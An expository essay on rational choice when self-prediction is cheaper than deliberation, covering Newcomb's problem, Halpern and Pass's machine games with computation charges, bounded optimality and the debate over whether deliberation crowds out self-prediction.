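# Rational choice when predictions of your own behavior are cheaper than deliberation

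## What it means to predict your own choice, and why the price of thinking matters

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose among options, given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can compare its options and take the best one without using any resources. For real agents, thinking takes time, attention, memory or electricity. An agent may use less of these by predicting what it will choose than by working the choice out.

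Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, describes someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, when the local pub sells two pizzas for the price of one. Suppose this person has chosen the pizza on eighteen of the last twenty Tuesdays. They have good evidence of what they will choose tonight before they think about it, since, as Hájek points out, past choices in similar situations bear on the next one, and so do the choices of similar people. They can make the prediction in a second or two, while weighing the price, the walk and what they ate for lunch might take ten minutes. Should they skip the ten minutes and order the pizza?

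Ordering the pizza would still be a decision, even with the forecast. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question each one answers. Whether you will have the pizza is a question anyone can ask and settle with evidence. When you decide, you settle whether to have it, which only you can do, by weighing considerations for and against pizza. In one of her examples, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him, credibly, that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He now predicts that he will walk, but to walk intentionally he still has to decide to. Hieronymi also thinks that predictions can properly feed into decisions. The volunteer might set off early because he expects to end up walking anyway and would rather not wait. So the diner may use a forecast as a reason, but whether it is a good reason depends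 on what the forecast is about.

### Two kinds of forecast

"I'll have the pizza" can be a prediction of two things. A *forecast of the deliberated answer* is a prediction of what the agent would conclude if it deliberated in full. Deliberation is the computation an agent uses to work out which option to take. A *forecast of the act* is a prediction of what the agent will do, including any effect the prediction has on that act. Either one is a *self-prediction* when the agent makes it about itself.

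In one of Hieronymi's cases, a friend comes close to forecasting the answer a woman will reach by deliberating. The woman is thinking about adopting a child. Her best friend, who knows how she reasons, is confident that she will do it, and she trusts the friend. But she does not yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to, and she has not decided. Hieronymi uses the case to argue that confidence about a decision need not get in the way of making it.

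For most choices the two forecasts agree, so they are easy to confuse. They disagree for Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, who has strong reason to write a review but knows from long experience that he won't. If he deliberated fully, he would conclude that he should write it, but the correct forecast of his act is that he won't. If he mistook that forecast for the conclusion of his own reasoning, he would think it better not to write the review. Hieronymi advises him to decline the invitation to review, so that he plans around his procrastination without changing his view of what would have been best.

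The two forecasts also differ in how they can fail. Suppose the diner forecasts that ten minutes of thought would favor pizza, and orders it. The forecast may be wrong, because with those ten minutes they would have remembered eating pizza at lunch and chosen Chinese. Eating the pizza doesn't change what they would have concluded, so the forecast is still wrong and the diner has a worse dinner. The diner can measure this kind of error by deliberating in full on a few randomly chosen Tuesdays and counting how often the answer matches the forecast.

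A forecast of an agent's act comes true whenever the agent follows it. If a diner predicts pizza and orders it because of the prediction, the prediction is correct, but a prediction of Chinese would have been correct too if the diner had followed it. Holton's course handout *Free Will XV* sets out the philosopher David Velleman's version of this point. Velleman takes an intention to be a self-fulfilling belief, the belief that you will do something as a result of having that very belief. Several incompatible beliefs of this sort may be open to you at once, and you will be right whichever one you affirm. Velleman bases an account of freedom on this. The same fact is a problem for anyone judging forecasts by their record, because a diner who follows every forecast will have twenty correct out of twenty whether the forecasts are good or bad.

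Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes a promise that is empty in the same way. Adam may take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each, and a trustworthy man promises him a further $100 if he acts rationally. Adam takes both boxes and collects the bonus, but the promise gave him no extra reason to take both. If the second box had been stuck and he had paid someone $11 to open it, counting on the $100, he would have acted irrationally and lost the bonus. Gaifman compares the promise to the sentence "What I am saying now is true", which leads to no contradiction but has nothing outside itself to make it true or false. Similarly, a forecast that comes true only because the agent follows it will turn out correct but gives the agent no guidance.

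This can do harm in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth, and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of slow-tumor patients and 40% of fast-tumor patients survive six months with treatment, and that only 20% of fast-tumor patients survive that long without it. When the hospital stops treating the fast-tumor patients, half of those who would have survived six months die within that time. The gap in survival between the groups grows from 30 points to 50, so the model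 separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

This holds beyond the example. For a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat everyone alike, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if the treatment helps both groups, reserving it for patients with good forecasts can never worsen the model's discrimination (its ability to rank survivors above non-survivors). They also found that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, then it has changed no outcomes and was useless for the decision. These forecasts concern survival rather than choice, but the same mechanism applies to an agent that acts on predictions of itself. Checking a prediction's accuracy afterward is the wrong way to judge its usefulness if the prediction helped produce the outcome.

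Agents sometimes defy a forecast of their own behavior. In the encyclopedia article *Self Prediction*, a man named Jones predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty, as usual, and then does the opposite to prove that he can do better. If an agent is paid to defy the forecast in this way, there may be no stable forecast.

### What the standard theory assumes

To judge when a forecast is worth following, we need a measure of how good a choice is, and the usual one is *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an option's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who dislikes studying. Passing is worth 1 to her if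 she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing is worth −8 and −2, respectively. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

When the outcome also depends on what other agents choose, the standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to confess. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confessing is the only equilibrium, even though both would get shorter sentences if both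 stayed silent. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, as long as the players may randomize. The payoffs in his proof don't depend on how much computation it takes to work out a strategy or produce the random numbers.

*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, without spending time or effort on reasoning. A logically omniscient person who learned the rules of chess would know at once whether White can force a win. In a passage that Hájek quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker observed that such an agent has no use for deliberation, because deliberating is a way of figuring out what one does not yet know. The agent also has no use for a prediction of what it would conclude by deliberating, since it already knows the answer.

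Now let thinking cost something. A *computation charge* is an amount subtracted from an agent's payoff for the time, memory or randomness its computation uses. Write *c* for the charge for deliberating in full, *p* for the price of a forecast, *q* for the probability that the forecast matches the deliberated answer, and *d* for the average loss when it doesn't. An agent that follows the forecast gives up *p* + (1 − *q*)*d* on average, against *c* for an agent that deliberates. Following the forecast is the better deal when

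*p* + (1 − *q*)*d* < *c*.

If the diner's forecast takes no effort and is right nine times in ten, and the wrong dinner loses them $5 worth of enjoyment, following the forecast loses them 50 cents' worth on average. Ten minutes of thought are worthwhile only if the diner values that time at less than 50 cents. For a choice between two jobs, where a mistake might cost $50,000, following an equally accurate forecast has an expected loss of $5,000, so some thinking seems worth the time.

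In the formula, the standard of a good choice is the answer the agent would reach by deliberating, so *q* must be the accuracy of a forecast of that answer. If *q* were instead the accuracy of a forecast of what the agent will actually do, an agent that always followed the forecast would make it 100% accurate. The expected loss would then be zero, and any option the forecast named would count as a good choice.

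### Newcomb's problem

Choosing is harder when someone else has already predicted your choice and acted on the prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A *predictor*, meaning a person or program whose forecast of your choice affects your payoff, has already set the contents of the opaque box. It put in the million if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this, including that the predictor is reliable.

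| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *evidential decision theory*, you weight each outcome by its probability given that you choose a particular option. Your choice is evidence about the prediction, so it is also evidence about the money. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses 95% confidence in the predictor, which makes taking one box worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. Taking both is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, and with these payoffs it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

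In *causal decision theory*, only the effects of your choice matter. The predictor filled the box before you chose, so your choice can't change what is in it. Let *x* be your probability that it holds the million. Taking only that box is then worth $1,000,000 × *x*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *x* is, so the causal answer is to take both.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and those who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing ask you to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would tell you to take both. On their view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them a better pair of boxes to choose from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist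 can still think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before any prediction is made, while holding that taking one box is a mistake once the money is in place. The debate has produced no consensus in fifty-seven years, as Neal (2026) notes at the start of his own attempt to settle it, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

The disagreement also arises in more ordinary situations, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose your partner thinks much as you do, and you are 80% confident that you will both make the same choice. You expect 2.4 years in prison if you stay silent and 4 years if you confess, so evidential decision theory recommends silence. Causal decision theory still recommends confessing, because your choice doesn't influence your partner's.

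### Where a cheap prediction comes from

The diner's forecast came from a *self-model*, a stored picture of the agent's own habits. Consulting it takes almost no effort, but it goes out of date when the habits or the circumstances change. A program that can reason about its own code may instead find a *proof* that it will take a certain option, without first comparing the options. An agent can also run a *simulation* of another agent's program to see what that agent will do before acting itself. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to simulate the thoughts of the person choosing. An exact simulation repeats every step of the reasoning it copies, so it saves effort only for an agent that has cheaper computing power or leaves the computation to someone else. A prediction can also come from an *outside observer*, such as the friend in the adoption case,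 who has watched the agent for years and can tell it what to expect.

An agent deciding whether to rely on a prediction has to ask how much effort it takes to obtain, what it predicts, and whether the agent's response changes it. Knowing its source is not enough. On an ordinary Tuesday, the diner can forecast their order with almost no effort, and the forecast is a fair guide to what they would choose after deliberating, as long as they really did weigh the options on some of those earlier Tuesdays. If they ordered pizza each time because they expected to, the record shows only that they follow their forecasts. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser spends no effort obtaining the prediction because they never see it. It predicts the act itself. The predictor has already used it to decide whether to put a million dollars in the box, and no response can change it after that.

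## A game that charges for computation: is this number prime?

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game that charges the player for computation. The player receives a random odd number with many digits and is asked whether it is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. A correct answer earns $2 and a wrong one costs $1,000. The player can also decline to answer and take $1.

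A logically omniscient player would know the answer on sight and collect $2. Under standard game theory, which ignores the cost of computation, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. But a correct answer earns only $1 more than declining, and for long enough numbers the work costs more than that. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline in those cases.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. Lipman (1991) quotes Savage's remark at the start of *How to Decide How to Decide How to*.

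Economists have studied decision makers with limited reasoning ability since Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes two approaches from the 1980s. Abraham Neyman limited how much computation players could do but didn't charge them for it. Ariel Rubinstein had players choose a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, and charged them more for machines with more states. Halpern and Pass extend Rubinstein's approach to programs of any kind.

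### Choosing a program instead of a move

In a *machine game*, each player chooses a program, and the payoffs depend on what the programs output and on their computation charges. Halpern and Pass's formal version, the *Bayesian machine game*, consists of:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to *m*;
- a set of machines that the players may choose from (Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program);
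- a set of possible *types*, where a player's type is their private information and serves as the input to their machine;
- a probability distribution over the types;
- a *complexity function* for each player, which gives a number for each machine running on each input;
- a utility function for each player, *uᵢ*(*t*, *a*, *c*), where *t* lists the types, *a* the machines' outputs and *c* their complexities.

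Complexity can stand for running time, memory, program length, or the difficulty of switching from a familiar strategy. The utility function determines how much it lowers a player's payoff. Because *c* covers every player's machine, a player's payoff can also depend on how long the others take. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) gives the example of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where a contestant who thinks for longer is more likely to be right, but another contestant may buzz in first.

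Let *Uᵢ* be player *i*'s expected utility, averaged over the types and any random numbers the machines use. A list of machines is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative machine *M′ᵢ*,

*Uᵢ*(*Mᵢ*, *M₋ᵢ*) ≥ *Uᵢ*(*M′ᵢ*, *M₋ᵢ*),

where *M₋ᵢ* stands for the other players' machines. This is the ordinary condition that nobody gains by switching, but now a player who thinks about switching has to count the difference in computation charges too.

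The prime game has only one player, so its equilibrium is simply the best machine. Halpern and Pass draw the number from the odd numbers between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, all equally likely. The machine prints 1 for "prime", 0 for "composite" (not prime) and 2 to decline. A machine that ignores its input and always prints the same thing takes one unit of time. Machines that take less than two units run free, and slower ones cost $2. Testing whether a number in this range is prime always takes more than two units. About one in 35 of these odd numbers is prime, which gives the following average payoffs:

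| Machine | Payoff before charge | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the number and answers | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| Always declines | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Always prints "composite" | about −$27 | $0 | about −$27 |
| Always prints "prime" | about −$971 | $0 | about −$971 |

So the best machine is the one that always declines. Yet for any particular number, some machine does better. If the number is prime, the machine that always prints 1 takes one unit of time, costs nothing to run and earns $2. If it is composite, the machine that always prints 0 does equally well.

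This can't happen in an ordinary Bayesian game, where a player who could do better for one type can change their strategy for that type and leave the rest alone. Repeating this for every type produces a strategy that is best for all of them. In the prime game, combining the two constant machines means printing 1 for primes and 0 for composites. A machine that does this has to tell primes from composites, which takes the computation that the constant machines avoid. Picking the right constant machine for a given number also requires knowing whether that number is prime.

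*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) points out that choosing the machine after seeing the number, rather than before, makes no difference when computation is free but can make a large difference when it isn't. Seeing the number helps only a player who can recognize a prime, however. To model a player who can't, the paper lets the player give some probability to "this number is prime" and some to "this number is composite", even though one of these is mathematically impossible. A player who sees a 31-digit number, can't test it and thinks it 34/35 likely to be composite should still decline.

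### Adding a free forecast

The player in Halpern and Pass's game has no forecast to consult. The calculation below extends their game and does not appear in their papers.

Lower the charge for testing from $2 to $0.80, and suppose the test is always right. Deliberating then nets $2 − $0.80 = $1.20, which is better than declining. Now a friend offers, for free, a forecast of the answer the test would give. This is a forecast of the deliberated answer, and because the test never errs, it is right about the number whenever it matches the test. Let *q* be the probability that it is right. A player who follows it wins $2 with probability *q* and loses $1,000 otherwise, so on average they get

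2*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,002*q* − 1,000.

With *q* = 0.9995 this is $1.499, and the player should follow the forecast. With *q* = 0.999 it is $0.998, which is worse than both testing and declining. Following the forecast therefore goes from the best option to the worst when its error rate rises from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000.

To beat declining, the forecast has to satisfy 1,002*q* − 1,000 > 1, or

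*q* > 1,001/1,002 ≈ 0.9990.

To beat deliberating at a charge of *c*, it has to satisfy 1,002*q* − 1,000 > 2 − *c*, or

*c* > 1,002(1 − *q*).

The right-hand side is the expected loss from mistakes, since a wrong answer leaves the player $1,002 worse off than a right one. At *q* = 0.9995 it is about 50 cents, which is less than the 80 cents for the test, but at *q* = 0.999 it is just over a dollar. This is the same comparison as for the diner's pizza, with a free forecast and a much more expensive mistake.

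A forecast is worth following only if it does better on average than both deliberating and declining. With an 80-cent charge, deliberating pays more than declining, and *q* must be above about 0.9992 to beat it. Once the charge is more than $1, declining pays more, so raising the charge further doesn't change the accuracy required. Even if testing cost a million dollars, following a forecast that is right 99% of the time would lose the player about $8 on average, so declining would still be better.

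The player should consider how likely this particular forecast is to be right, which can differ a lot from the forecaster's average accuracy. Suppose the friend misclassifies one in 2,000 primes and one in 2,000 composites. Among 70,000 of these odd numbers there are about 2,000 primes and 68,000 composites, so the friend calls one prime composite and 34 composites prime. Of the 2,033 forecasts of "prime", 34 are wrong, and following them loses about $15 each on average. Of the 67,967 forecasts of "composite", one is wrong, and following them earns about $1.99 each on average. The player should accept a forecast of "composite" and run the test after a forecast of "prime". This nets about $1.96 per number, compared with $1.50 for following every forecast and $1.20 for testing every number.

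A forecast of the act would be no use here. The player could make it come true by following it and still lose $1,000.

### What a computational hint is worth

A player deciding how much to pay for a forecast can use what decision theorists call the *value of information*, which is how much learning a fact beforehand would raise the player's average payoff. In an example from Halpern and Pass, an investor can buy a bond that yields 1 for certain, or a stock that yields 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise. The stock yields 2/3 on average, so the investor buys the bond. If they could learn beforehand how the stock would do, they would buy it in the good case and the bond in the bad case, for an average of (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 1 = 7/3. The value of this information is therefore 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

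This measure goes wrong when the information only makes a computation easier. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe that contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to whoever learns it. The combination is a string of 40 binary digits, and there is time to try about a million combinations (2²⁰) out of roughly a trillion (2⁴⁰). Someone offers to reveal the first 20 digits. On the usual calculation this hint is worth nothing, because it leaves the secret number as uncertain as before. But it leaves only 2²⁰ combinations, few enough to try them all, so it raises the expected winnings from about 95 cents to $1,000,000.

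Halpern and Pass's *value of computational information* gives the right result by comparing programs instead of actions. It is

E[ sup over *M* of E(*u_M* | the hint) ] − sup over *M* of E(*u_M*).

Here *u_M* is the payoff from running program *M*, charges included. The first term is the agent's expected payoff if it can pick its program after learning the hint, averaged over the possible hints. The second is its expected payoff from the best program it could pick without the hint. (The formula uses "sup", the least upper bound, because an infinite set of programs may have no best member.) In another version of the prime game, a correct answer earns 10, declining earns 1, and the program has to finish before a deadline. If primes and composites are equally likely, an agent without a good test can't expect much more than 1. Learning of a program that always answers correctly and on time would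 raise that to 10, so the information is worth close to 9.

The same measure gives the value of the friend's forecast. With *q* = 0.9995 whichever answer it gives, the forecast raises the player's expected payoff from $1.20 to $1.499, so the player should pay up to about 30 cents for it. If testing costs the original $2, the player would otherwise decline and take $1, so the forecast is worth about 50 cents.

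A hint can also be worthless because using it takes too much work. Halpern and Pass describe a player who earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. A blind guess is worth 1 on average. Seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find the number by repeated halving, so a conversation with an informant who answers them is worth 99. Suppose the informant instead sends the product of two large primes and reveals the number only if the player factors the product. This conversation would also be worth 99 if computation were free. If the game charges for computation, factoring may cost more than the prize, in which case the conversation is worth about nothing.

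### When randomizing costs extra

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium assumes that players can randomize without a penalty. Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors to show that an equilibrium may not exist when randomizing is penalized. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a draw. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. In the machine game, each player chooses a program to play for them. The game subtracts 1 from the player's payoff if the program plays a fixed move and 2 if it randomizes.

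This game has no equilibrium if randomizing carries any extra charge, however small. A randomizing player's expected result before charges is an average over the moves in their mixture, so at least one of those moves must do as well as the average when played every time against the same opponent. The player would gain by switching to that move, because they would do at least as well and avoid the extra charge. So in equilibrium neither player randomizes. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning, and that player would gain by switching to the move that beats the opponent's.

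As a result, no forecast of both players' programs could stay correct once both players had heard it, because whatever the predicted pair, one player would gain by switching to a different program.

Charging only for long computations has the same effect. A program that tosses at most *T* fair coins can produce only probabilities of the form *k*/2^*T*, which never equal one third. To play each move with probability exactly one third, a program must allow for an unlimited number of tosses. For example, it could toss two coins, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails and scissors on tails then heads, and try again on two tails. If the first 10,000 steps are free and later ones aren't, exact randomization always carries a small expected charge, while a fixed move is free. But if both players stop after 10,000 tosses and play rock in the rare case that all of them were tails, neither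 can gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

If the game does not charge for randomizing, an equilibrium does exist. Halpern and Pass assume finitely many deterministic programs and types, and probabilities and payoffs that a program can compute. Players may choose among the deterministic programs at random and are charged only for the one they run. The proof treats each program as a single move in an ordinary game, with its charge already included in the payoff. Nash's theorem then gives an equilibrium in which players randomize over programs. The probabilities in that equilibrium might be numbers that no program can compute, so the proof must also show that some equilibrium has computable probabilities. The conditions for an equilibrium are a set of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg, if such a set has a solution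 in the real numbers, it also has one in the computable numbers.

In practice, players who want to be unpredictable may not need exact randomness. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players switch the side they serve to more often than they would by chance. The receiver could in principle exploit this, but Halpern and Pass suggest that working out the pattern takes concentration, so an imperfectly random serve is good enough if the advantage of predicting it does not justify the effort.

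### Why a charge for memory can make cooperation rational

Halpern and Pass also use computation charges to explain why people cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of their version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (stay silent) and −3 if both defect (confess). If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets −5. Both players know the number of rounds, *N*. In the last round, cooperating can't lead to later cooperation, so both should defect. Since both will defect then regardless, the same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Defecting in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, yet in experiments people often cooperate, and they do better than players who always defect.

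One simple strategy, *tit for tat*, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's previous move. It needs no memory in this model because the game supplies that move as an input. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points but requires keeping count of the rounds.

Let *α* be the charge for using memory, and let a point in each round be worth *δ* times a point in the round before, with *δ* between 0.5 and 1. Defecting in round *N* then gains 2*δ*^*N*, so keeping count doesn't pay if

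*α* ≥ 2*δ*^*N*.

A player could also defect without keeping count. Defecting for the first time in an earlier round *k* gains 2*δ*^*k*, but the opponent retaliates in the next round, and the player then loses at least 6*δ*^(*k*+1). With *δ* above 0.5, the loss is larger than the gain. Defecting at random doesn't help either, since a player with no memory can't save the defection for the last round. So when *N* is more than 2 and the memory charge is large enough, both players playing tit for tat is an equilibrium. Longer games need a smaller charge. With *δ* = 0.9, the charge has to be about 0.7 points for ten rounds, but only about 0.01 for 50.

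This kind of explanation can be made to fit almost anything. Halpern and Pass admit that any strategy a program can carry out can be made the best one by setting high enough charges for every alternative. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a bother. To test their explanation of tit for tat, they also propose showing the players how many rounds remain. If people then behave differently, keeping count was probably a burden. Without such evidence, explaining cooperation by a computation charge is only a guess.

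### Who pays for choosing the program?

The main objection to machine games is that they charge players for running a program but not for choosing it. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this. They assume that players know the charge for every program and which program is best, which they think is appropriate when players have enough experience of the game. A newcomer to the prime game would also need to think to work out that declining is better than testing.

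The forecast calculation has the same gap, because it takes *q* as known. The player could estimate *q* by testing numbers in full and comparing the results with the forecasts. In 10,000 tests, a forecaster with 99.95% accuracy makes about 5 mistakes and one with 99.9% accuracy makes about 10. So it takes thousands of tests to tell a forecaster worth following from one who isn't. At 80 cents each, 10,000 tests cost $8,000, far more than the game's $2 prize.

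It seems natural to charge for the choice of program as well, but the player then has to decide how to choose, which also takes computation. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. The first problem is how much to save. A fuller description includes ways of thinking about how much to save, and a still fuller one includes ways of choosing among those. Each addition has the same justification as the one before. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the general point that whenever an agent adds a level of reasoning to save resources at the levels below, the new level uses resources of its own. The higher levels aren't necessarily easier. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that several problems of this kind are computationally hard, including how to divide limited thinking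 time among several tasks.

Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, gives an argument that seems to rule out deliberation. Someone at a fork in the road can go left, go right, or calculate which is better and then go that way. They could take whichever road the calculation would favor without the effort of calculating, so calculating is never the best option. The argument has the same flaw as telling the player in the prime game to pick the machine that prints the right answer, which is good advice only for someone who already knows the answer. Schwarz concludes that perfectly rational agents never calculate anything, and that we need a different account of rationality for agents who do. In one possible account, the agent chooses a way of deciding before it chooses a road, which he thinks is roughly what Halpern's models do. He isn't convinced, because it is unclear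 why an agent that can choose a way of deciding without first deliberating about it can't choose a road the same way.

Lipman tries to show that the regress has an end. If people choose actions imperfectly because choosing better takes effort, he asks, why assume that they choose their decision procedures perfectly? In his example, an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent might compute the answer, look for an approximation, or buy a book of algorithms to help choose a method. Lipman starts with the set of actions, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those, and so on. Infinitely many steps may still not be enough, because at each finite level the agent can investigate only the levels below it and never the sequence as a whole. He proves that if the construction continues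 far enough beyond these infinitely many levels, it reaches a set of options that already includes every way of investigating itself. The proof assumes a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. The levels are part of the economist's description of the problem, so the agent doesn't have to go through them and just takes the option that looks best to it.

This shows that the assumption of an optimal procedure is consistent, but not how to find one. Thorstad objects that these enormous sets of options look less and less like the problems people face, because the effort of solving each level rises quickly and the benefit soon shrinks. He would judge an action by its own expected utility and, separately, a way of thinking by its expected utility, including the effort it takes. So it can be rational to use a quick method that sometimes produces an irrational choice. Suppose a bat and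 a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. Thorstad considers the 10-cent answer irrational, but thinks it may have been rational to rely on intuition, since checking every intuition would take too much effort.

### Choosing the program in advance

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by asking a different question. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed that a rational agent should maximize expected utility with the cost of deliberation taken into account. Russell and Subramanian read this as a demand to find the best deliberation for each decision, and finding it takes time as well. They ask instead which program would do best over all the situations the agent is likely to meet, given the computer it runs on. An agent with that program is *bounded-optimal*.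 In symbols, the program is

*l*_opt = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**),

where *l* ranges over the programs that machine *M* can run and *V* is the expected value of running *l* in the set of environments **E**. The time a program spends thinking counts automatically, because it affects what the agent does and when.

Russell and Subramanian's example is chess under tournament rules on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. No program can play perfectly within the time limit. But the memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them would score best against a given set of opponents. That program is bounded-optimal even if it never calculates how long it should deliberate. They also interpret Neyman's work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as being about the best program under a memory limit, because he showed that players can sustain cooperation if they choose among automata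 of limited size.

In simple cases, the best program can be identified exactly. Suppose an agent faces a series of separate decisions, has several procedures for making them and pays a fixed price for each unit of time. The best program is then the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its time. In the prime game with an 80-cent test and *q* = 0.9995 for every forecast, the procedures are declining ($1), testing ($1.20) and following the forecast ($1.499), so the best program follows the forecast. If the friend is less reliable about "prime" than about "composite", the agent can also compare the procedure of testing only after a forecast of "prime", which is then the best at $1.96.

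Someone still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for some kinds of procedure, a designer who learns the procedures and estimates their quality from enough sample decisions will very probably end up with a program close to the best. In their setup the learning takes place outside the agent, so it uses none of the agent's own computation. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that research on reasoning about reasoning generally describes the best solution but neglects how evolution, development or the agent itself would arrive at it.

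Under bounded optimality, a designer therefore pays the cost of choosing in advance and can spread it over many decisions. Suppose the designer spends $8,000 on 10,000 tests to establish that the friend's forecasts of "composite" are safe to accept. The resulting rule earns about 76 cents more per number than testing every time, so it recovers the $8,000 after about 10,500 numbers. Someone who expects to play only once should run the test and take the $1.20.

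## A bet on your own choice: can a deliberating agent hold odds on what it will do?

The diner who forecasts pizza predicts their own choice from evidence. Some philosophers think nobody can rationally do this while still deciding. Hájek introduces the dispute with a choice between red and white wine. In the afternoon, you might think you are 60% likely to order the red. Once you start weighing the two wines, these philosophers think, you can't rationally assign any probability to ordering the red until you've decided, though the waiter can.

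Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 for the thesis that Isaac Levi, its best-known defender, summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, a person who is choosing can't be certain of taking or not taking a particular option. In the strong version, they can't assign it any probability. If the strong version is right, an agent can't use a 90% reliable forecast of its own choice while it deliberates.

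Hieronymi rejects even the weak version, because an outcome can be certain and still depend on your decision, as in her adoption case. There can also be nothing to decide about an uncertain outcome. For example, a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do.

### The betting argument

Decision theorists often measure probabilities by bets. If 70 cents is your price for either buying or selling a bet that pays $1 if it rains, your probability of rain is 70%. The ratio of price to prize is your *betting rate*. Spohn argued that no such rate exists for a bet on your own act.

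Suppose white wine is worth 40 cents more to you than red. A friend offers you a bet on "I will choose red" that costs $1 and pays $1.50. If you buy it and order red, you gain 50 cents and lose 40 cents' worth of enjoyment, which leaves you 10 cents ahead. The friend then offers a smaller bet instead, which costs 40 cents and pays 60. Ordering red would now gain you only 20 cents, so you refuse the bet and drink the white. These are Rabinowicz's numbers, scaled down. The price is two thirds of the prize in both bets, so if your willingness to bet measured your belief, you would treat them alike. Instead, you accept a bet only if ordering red would gain you more than 40 cents. Before the offer you may have thought red only 20% likely, which would make the $1.50 bet worth 30 cents, yet you would pay almost $1.10 for it.

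Rabinowicz points out that this assumes you are sure to order red once you have bought the bet. Without that assumption, one can still argue that the offer changes how likely you are to order red, so the price you accept can't measure your earlier probability. But a bet offered today on next week's wine would also change how likely you are to order red then, and Levi allows people to have probabilities for their future choices.

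Rabinowicz and Hájek both conclude that the problem is measuring probabilities by bets. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he imagines he would still be awake at 5 a.m. The bet would keep him awake, but that is no reason to deny that he had a probability for falling asleep before anyone offered it.

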